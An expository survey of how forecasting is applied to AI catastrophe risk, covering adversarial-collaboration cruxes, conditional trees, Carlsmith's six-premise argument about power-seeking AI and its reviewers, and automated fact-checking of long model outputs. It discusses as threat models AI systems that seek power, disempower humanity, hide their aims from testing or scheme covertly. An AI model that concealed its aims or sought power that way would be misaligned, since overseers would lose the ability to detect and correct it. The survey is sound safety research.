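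Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into a compromise of 22%. With that weighting, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point narrower than before. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

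Even that one-point narrowing depends on using the compromise probability for the finding. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael, like Mara, cannot expect to end up with a higher or lower forecast on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The pair would converge, on average, only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding. Short-term questions can therefore settle a long-term dispute only if the two sides also disagree about the short term, and about events that both consider relevant. Sceptics could not expect to raise their forecasts much in any case, because somebody who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%.

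Some answers would increase the disagreement between the groups. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement of its median pair by about 10%, since the concerned participant would probably become slightly more worried and the sceptic's view wouldn't change.

Much of the dispute was about dates after 2030 and kinds of evidence that the 2030 questions didn't cover. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They also disagreed about how far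 to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Better questions might have resolved more of the dispute. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so several surprises together could change people's forecasts more than the figures for single events suggest.

### Conditional trees

Finding 250 ideas through months of debate is a lot of work for a few good questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic method that starts from the distant outcome and works through the events that might lead to it.

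1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the ultimate outcome, here human extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The expert thinks of events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, that would greatly raise that probability. The expert picks the best one and gives a new probability of extinction, assuming that it happens.
3. Still assuming that it happened, the expert repeats the exercise for a later date, and then for one later still. The result is one branch of a tree of increasingly serious warnings.
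4. Question writers turn the events into resolvable forecasts with precise thresholds.
5. Forecasters give quick answers to every question. The researchers use these to discard the weaker ones, collect slower forecasts on the rest, and calculate each question's value of information.
6. For the best few, forecasters estimate every combination of answers. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, which the researchers can draw as a full tree.

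Hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then compared some of these with the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative interview question, about AI systems shutting many people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections or housing, gave superforecasters 3.6% of the maximum possible information. The most informative popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, gave them 0.3%.

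The comparison is based on eight people, and their opinions varied so much that every question was of little or no use to at least one of them. It also measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030. Until then, a high value of information means that a question matters to someone's current view of AI risk, which may be wrong.

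*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an easier way to use such trees in a dispute, which is to put one's own probabilities into an opponent's tree and calculate the result. This can show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events belong in the tree.

### Rigour against relevance

Analysts were breaking big questions into forecastable parts before these studies. In *Future Indices* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used crowd forecasts of measurable indicators to inform larger policy questions. To follow relations between the United States and China, an analyst might ask for forecasts of trade volumes, student visas and naval incidents, and see whether they point to more or less hostility. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* traces a similar idea to Peter Scoblic and the psychologist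 Philip Tetlock, who proposed clusters of questions that would show early which of several imagined futures was arriving. People still have to choose the indicators and decide how much each one matters.

Tetlock, a co-author of both of the institute's studies, has long argued that it is hard to make forecasting questions both rigorous and relevant, because the ones anyone can score tend to be narrow and the ones decision-makers care about tend to be vague. The adversarial collaboration ran into this problem with instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown. Both groups considered it important. But when the researchers asked whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it by 2030, the answer had no value to the median member of either group. One participant thought such a demonstration was too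 easy to be informative. Another said the forecast depended almost entirely on who would judge what counted.

A positive answer to the concerned group's question about a solution to the alignment problem would have cut that group's median estimate of the risk to 2%. However, a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution was good enough, and the median sceptic would have ignored the panel's verdict.

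Value of information measures a question's relevance as a number, so a question writer can see how much relevance the question loses when it is given a precise threshold. McCaslin and colleagues note that most earlier research was about making forecasts more accurate, and little of it was about which questions were worth asking.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A funder or government might want to use these conditional forecasts to choose what to do. But a new law may pass because AI has become more alarming, so a forecast that people would worry more about AI if the law passed doesn't necessarily mean the law is a bad idea.

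In a hypothetical example, the state of AI will look either alarming or calm by 2030, and a safety law reduces the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

| | AI looks alarming | AI looks calm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 30% | 2% |

The law passes in 38% of cases, made up of 24% in which AI looks alarming and 14% in which it looks calm. In the cases where it passes, the risk is (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.01) / 0.38, or 13%. A similar calculation gives a risk of 4.7% in the cases where it doesn't. A forecaster who reports these figures is correct, but a reader could conclude that the law nearly triples the risk. To find the law's effect, one has to keep the chances of the two situations fixed. Passing the law in both would give a risk of 0.3 ×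 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%, and passing it in neither would give 10.4%. The law therefore cuts the risk by 3.7 percentage points.

For a crux, 13% and 4.7% are the right numbers, because the purpose is to find out what people would learn from the news. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered with this meaning in mind, and they warn that the answers don't show whether an event would itself be good or bad. Participants' views on explosive economic growth show how much an event's effects can differ from what people infer from it. Ten participants said a year of more than 15% world growth by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would do neither. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

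If a lottery decided whether to pass the law, its passing would be no evidence about the state of AI, and the forecasts conditional on each result would be 6.7% and 10.4%. Governments are unlikely to decide laws this way, but a foundation could use a lottery to choose between applications it considers equally good. It could ask advisers for forecasts that count only if the lottery decides, and follow the losing applicants as a fair comparison group. The foundation would learn little about applications it would clearly accept or reject.

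Careful wording can partly serve the same purpose. In this example, separate forecasts for the alarming and calm situations would show that the law helps in both. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes extending this to many background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI forecaster. The answer is still wrong if the list omits something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Asking at the moment of decision, when the forecaster knows everything the decision-maker knows, also helps because the choice then gives the forecaster no new information.

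Such forecasts are difficult to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Alexander reports that the institute is testing them in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and continue playing. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

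### How forecasts about AI have fared

Most of the 2023 cruxes don't resolve until 2030, but other forecasts about AI have already resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Several came from the institute's LEAP panel, which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most members did on both benchmarks in the table.

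| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
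| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters that summer still gave only a 5% chance of this happening within the year.

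The tournament from which the institute recruited its sceptics shows the same pattern. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Not every forecast underestimated progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. Forecasters may be overconfident more often than they underestimate progress. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*,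 Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer.

Many of Todd's misses also share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often assumed a rate between the new, faster trend and the older, slower one. That one mistake will make many benchmark forecasts wrong together, so ten such misses are much weaker evidence of poor judgment than ten unrelated ones.

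### From a short-term record to a view about 2100

A sceptic who badly underestimated AI progress could still be right about 2100. For example, a sceptic might give fast progress only a 10% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% if progress is fast and about 0.06% if it is slow, for a total of 0.1%. Learning that progress is fast would raise the total to 0.5%, which is five times higher but still a fortieth of the concerned group's 20%. The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

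The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, but they seem to have reasoned that killing everyone would be hard and that society would react to early signs of danger. On one question, they expected more of AI than the concerned group did. Their median probability that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 20%, while the concerned group's was 10%. If the results of 2026 meet that question's criteria, the sceptics made the better forecast, though neither group thought the answer would change its estimate of the risk much.

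A poor forecasting record should change an extreme probability by a larger factor than a moderate one. To stand by 0.1%, a forecaster has to be almost certain that their general picture of AI is right. Suppose a sceptic makes a run of bad forecasts and decides there is a 10% chance that the concerned group's picture is right instead. The sceptic's estimate should then rise from 0.1% to about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%), roughly a twentyfold increase. A concerned participant who gives the sceptics' picture a 10% chance should only go from 20% to about 18%.

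This argument depends on where the 10% comes from, since anyone with an alarming theory could ask for the same concession. One reader of the institute's summary argued that when a long argument fails to convince people chosen for their good predictive records, that is strong evidence against it. But superforecasters earned those records mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and they have since done worse than the experts on questions about AI. Their doubts are still some evidence against the argument, though weaker than their reputation might suggest.

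The institute leaves open how much the 2030 results should affect trust in forecasts for 2100. The results will test expectations about AI's abilities and society's early reactions, which both sides use in their reasoning, but will be much less useful for deciding how to combine those expectations. Many sceptics reached a low probability of catastrophe by treating it as a chain of premises that must all hold, while some in the concerned group treated survival that way. Someone could forecast every event up to 2030 correctly without learning which side had set up the problem well.

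## An argument about AI catastrophe split into six premises

Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought an AI catastrophe would happen only if several premises all held. Someone who reasons this way can list the premises, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities together. A critic can then dispute one number rather than the whole conclusion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and take it from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy because the argument worried him, but he estimated the probability at only about 5%.

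### The premises and their probabilities

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

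| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
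| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities can be multiplied because each one is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. For example, 65% is the chance of high-impact failures if people can build APS systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to make.

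Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty is fairly low because the premise covers only the situations a system would meet once deployed. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they successfully hide their aims. If alignment does prove difficult, he thinks some careless developers will probably deploy dangerous systems and put pressure on others to follow. He gives disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control, and people would have strong reasons to respond.

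Carlsmith describes all these numbers as unstable. The lowest figures he found reasonable for every premise gave about 1%, the highest gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think were more likely.

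### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. It asked only for rough figures and warned in the questionnaire that the claims were "imprecisely operationalized". Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%.

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later asked 21 of them to review the same premises. They wrote their reviews alone in September 2022, then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The table shows their median final forecasts from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original figures and those of five reviewers.

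| Judge | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
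| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimated the total risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons that the total alone would not reveal. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070 but thought serious failures were almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer was confident about the technology and expected people to learn from early warnings in time. If it became clear tomorrow that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

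Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although the two don't differ dramatically on any premise. Three of their figures are identical, which may mean that Aschenbrenner started from Carlsmith's numbers and changed the ones he disputed. His other three are lower by factors of 1.9 to 2.6, which multiply to the tenfold difference. Modest disagreements over several premises can therefore multiply into a large one, and settling any one of them would leave most of the gap.

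The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is more concentrated. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, and their medians for these multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his estimates. They were far more optimistic about the last three. If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5%. The largest single difference, a factor of eight, was over disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

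The invited reviewers' disagreement was spread more widely across the premises. Soares answered a shorter version of the argument, and Thorstad and one anonymous reviewer gave some answers far below 1%. The other nine reviewers' answers differed by a factor of about nine on both timelines and high-impact failures, about five on both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and at most two on incentives and catastrophe.

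Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and without convincing arguments he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

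### Which premises anyone could settle

The timelines premise is the easiest to turn into a resolvable forecast, but even this would take work. An AI system solving the Navier–Stokes problem would be evidence of advanced capability and much weaker evidence of strategic awareness, which depends on how the system represents the consequences of gaining power. One superforecaster read "strategic awareness" in two ways and gave a complete set of answers for each. Carlsmith says that none of the premises is precise enough for a prediction market, but warns that a very precise version could leave out many of the scenarios that matter.

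Observers could judge incentives fairly well from what companies build and customers buy. The threshold for high-impact failures is $1 trillion in damage, and accountants could estimate whether losses had passed it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the AI systems had been seeking power or had only malfunctioned, and whether the people using them were to blame.

The premise about alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build a flawed one, and people may never seriously attempt the first. If every developer deploys a flawed system, that could be because safe ones were much harder to build or because nobody tried to build them.

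The disempowerment premise can be usefully resolved only as false. If the earlier premises came true and people are still in charge in 2070, a forecaster can mark it false. If it is true, there may be nobody left with the power to run a forecasting contest, and no observation on a given date could establish that the loss of control was permanent.

The catastrophe premise depends on how good or bad a world run by such AI systems would be, so no event would settle it. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because the systems' values might turn out better than human ones. Another reviewer, Christian Tarsney, thought that in some of these worlds people ought to have given the systems power voluntarily. Carlsmith thinks the premise is largely a matter of ethics, so he is less willing to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40%.

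Carlsmith and the superforecasters therefore disagreed mostly about the premises that are hardest to check against events. They nearly agreed on timelines and incentives, the two that observers could check most easily. Each later premise is also conditional on the earlier ones, so if nobody can build APS systems by 2070, the other five will never be tested.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

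Several reviewers thought that splitting the argument into six premises had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Nate Soares makes the same criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, and that multiplying the resulting probabilities gives a small number.

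| Probability given to every stage | Three stages | Six stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

The arithmetic in the table is correct. If all six conditional probabilities are 90%, their product is 53%. The fallacy is to give a premise 90% when assuming the earlier premises are true should have raised its probability to 98%.

A hidden common cause can produce this mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is badly prepared for AI, in which case each of six premises independently has a 95% chance of being true. Otherwise, each independently has a 45% chance. Each premise then has a 70% probability on its own, and multiplying 70% by itself for all six gives 12%. But each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that the world is badly prepared, which makes the next one more likely. The probabilities of each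 premise, given that the earlier ones are true, are 70%, 79%, 86%, 90%, 93% and 94%, and their product is 37%. A forecaster who used 70% for all six would get an answer about a third of the correct one, even though each estimate was right on its own.

Soares thinks the forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake when he broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. A candidate who has survived the early stages probably has some strength that will help in the later ones.

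Soares offers his own numbers as further evidence. He gave the three premises of a shorter version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly filled in all six and got 69%, even though he was watching for the fallacy. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The gap was proportionally much larger for two of the superforecasters. Their answers multiply to about 0.4% and 0.007%, but they put the total at 15% and 5%. They may have counted catastrophes that the premises leave out, or overlooked that the later questions were conditional. Comparing the product with a direct estimate is therefore a useful consistency check.

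Whether an argument splits catastrophe or survival into a chain of conditions can matter even more than the length of the chain. Soares sketches an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers work on the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same caution therefore leads to a large risk of catastrophe here, although it led to a small one when the conditions were for catastrophe.

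Carlsmith replied that this depends on humanity needing all three conditions, which is doubtful. For example, a competent research community might solve the problem in under 20 years. If humanity had an even chance of surviving when one or more conditions failed, its overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 61%, so the claim that all three conditions are necessary matters more than the probabilities assigned to them.

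He also answered more generally that some claims really do require many things to happen, and that stating them in one piece hides this. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He makes the same point in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. And he thinks his own premises are close to the minimum, because any story in which AI takes power from all of humanity will involve a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

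Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises to test whether the number of premises had affected his answer. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he already knew the six-premise result and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent. He also restated the premises as claims that things will go well, in case readers feel it is more respectable to doubt a claim than to accept it. But this version gives humanity six separate ways to avoid catastrophe, so it has the same structure and doesn't answer Soares's objection.

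The reviewers' results fit both positions. Their median of just under 3% is close to the 1.6% that comes from giving each of the six premises a 50% chance, as Soares would expect. But their estimates covered almost the whole range from zero to 77%, so people with firm views could express them in this format.

Carlsmith partly conceded the point about common causes. He was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do far worse. But he couldn't see why the technical difficulty of alignment would be connected to how soon APS systems arrive or how well governments respond. The best link he could suggest was evidential, in that the early premises coming true would give people more reason to trust pessimists such as Yudkowsky about the rest.

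In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says it takes "discriminating taste" to divide an argument in the right places. A good division turns an important common cause into a separate premise that people can argue about. Nobody has a test for whether a division is good in this sense. Choosing the premises is part of what Carlsmith elsewhere calls conceptual research, and the choice is about as hard to check as the conclusion.

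### Putting the pieces back together

Pieces of evidence, like premises, can mislead a reader who treats them as separate when they are connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers written by AI agents, each giving some reason to believe that the next AI system isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Each paper may be sound on its own, but a reader who combines them can still reach a badly wrong conclusion if the papers share an assumption.

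Some invented numbers show how badly. Suppose the odds that the new system is dangerous start at even, and each study halves them. If the studies are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 in 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, and that if it is false the studies are worthless. In that case the risk is still 50%, so the total is

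0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

The shared assumption has made the risk about fifty times higher. Ten more studies of the same kind would leave the risk at 5%, because they can't reduce the part that comes from the assumption. If one good study of the assumption itself cut the chance that it's false from 10% to 2%, the risk would fall to about 1%.

This calculation simplifies by treating the ten results as no evidence about whether the assumption is true. In practice they might be evidence. Suppose that when the assumption is true, a safe system passes every study and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each. If worthless studies always give a pass, ten passes in a row raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%, and the risk rises to about 9%. If worthless studies instead give a pass or a fail at random, they would almost never give ten passes, so the assumption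 is almost certainly true and the risk falls back to about 0.1%. A safety researcher therefore needs to know what results the studies would have given if they were worthless.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem when AI systems do the research, since copies of one model have the same training and may repeat the same mistakes. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. Two coin tosses give an example with three facts: whether the first coin is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A reviewer who compared research papers only in pairs would miss a connection like this.

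Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which others, with probabilities attached. This makes the assumed connections visible but can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Another remedy is to have an AI agent pick out a few key papers, which leaves fewer connections to model, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. They also suggest testing directly whether AI systems can forecast sets of related events, because the outcomes would show how well the systems had accounted for the connections.

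The 33 sets of answers about AI risk are worth considerably less as evidence than 33 independent opinions, because all the reviewers and superforecasters read the same report and answered in terms of the same six premises. An important route to disaster or safety that Carlsmith overlooked could distort every answer in the same direction. Carlsmith also notes that the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being worried about them.

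### Pieces that still need judgment

Methods for supervising AI by dividing up a task usually assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every piece. A person checking single facts in a long answer can often do this. Bowkis and colleagues describe a much harder piece, which is judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed AI model is to whether a different, more capable system is scheming. Experts may agree about what happened in the experiment and still disagree about how much it matters, and if they get this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment is wrong too.

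Carlsmith's premises contain many questions of this kind. A forecaster estimating the chance that a trillion-dollar failure leads to the loss of all human control has to decide how much to learn from past disasters. Soares points to Covid-19, which did enormous damage without leading governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but also cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which some countries greatly reduced their use of nuclear power. Soares and Carlsmith could disagree more precisely if they divided the premise into the chances that people notice the danger, that governments agree on a response, and that the response works. They would still need to decide whether AI is more like virus research or nuclear power.

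After reading the superforecasters' reviews, Carlsmith suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations were relevant. He added that weighing considerations is harder to argue about and may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage.

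## Long answers split into single facts

Carlsmith's premises were nearly as hard to judge as his conclusion. A biography divides into claims that are much easier to judge, such as where someone was born and which prizes they won, and anyone with a good encyclopaedia can check them. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that automatically divide long answers from language models into such claims and check them.

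### From a text to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators looked these up in Wikipedia. The score for a text is its factual precision:

precision = supported statements / all statements

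A system's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. When two annotators checked the same texts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program to do it. The program's estimates of a system's FActScore had an error of less than 2%. An average can be this accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted facts offset wrongly rejected ones.

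Two programs from 2024 extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE, by Jerry Wei and colleagues, searches Google for evidence instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only verifiable statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that this avoids treating every statement in a text as a checkable fact.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. The second, in 1911, was for chemistry, and it was richly deserved." A typical checker now does the following:

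1. It splits the text into statements, including "The second was for chemistry".
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone: "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was for chemistry."
3. It drops "it was richly deserved", which no source could settle.
4. It searches for evidence on each remaining statement.
5. It labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.
6. It divides the number of supported statements by the total, here 3/3.

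A language model usually splits the answer into single statements. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also requires the model to restore any times, causes and comparisons that a statement lost when it was cut from its sentence.

A checker that searches less can be more accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared several checkers with the majority verdict of three people. SAFE, which runs five searches per fact, agreed with the people 84.5% of the time. It cost $0.49 and took 28 minutes per answer. BAFE, which runs one search per fact, agreed with them 89.3% of the time and cost less than a seventh as much. SAFE may have agreed less often because the extra search results interfered with its verdicts.

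*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by checking whole sentences and breaking up only the structurally complicated ones. Its checker ran about 21 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. On sentences that both covered, it was about as accurate as VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported ones (about 74%), but better at telling contradicted sentences from those that lacked evidence. Much of its accuracy came from running a second search on sentences the first had left unresolved. In one test, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 52%.

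### Research reports and their citations

AI agents now search the web and write long, cited reports, known as deep research reports. The simplest check is whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said a British investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price for Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed.

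The Synopsys claim was true but had no real source. A claim can also be false despite having a real source, if that source is wrong or out of date. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore uses separate verdicts for whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. It also allows a verdict of partial support when a source backs only one part of a claim.

Even specialists find these reports hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to judge sentences from reports in their own fields. The researchers included 143 sentences with known answers, 120 of which they had altered to introduce an error. The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 errors.

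The experts then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three successively stronger AI agents, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. When they were right and an agent was wrong, they usually kept their answer. But in the cases that Huang and colleagues tabulated, the experts never corrected a wrong answer when the agent was wrong too.

The table shows how automatic checkers did on 621 claims from the reports. About 255 of these were unsupported, so a checker that approved every claim would have been right about 59% of the time.

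| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| Approving every claim | about 59% | none |
| DeepFact's agent, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact's agent, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

VeriScore and SAFE did worse than approving everything because they rejected most of the true claims. They check claims against the short extracts that a search engine returns, but the support for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. DeepFact's agent retrieves the documents and runs follow-up queries on them, which makes it expensive at $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. The agent's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because the experts revised the benchmark's answers after reading verdicts from versions of the same agent. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, it matched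 84.6% of the existing labels.

### The same text in different pieces

A text's score also depends on how the program splits it. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. The answer ends by saying that the jet's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. FActScore's method produced the statement "One factor is its performance in combat situations", without specifying what it is a factor in. VeriScore's method left the remark out.

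Hu and colleagues tested several checkers on the same texts, both whole and split into pieces. For each checker, the table shows the average of its accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Checker | Whole | VeriScore's pieces | FActScore's pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weaker) | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
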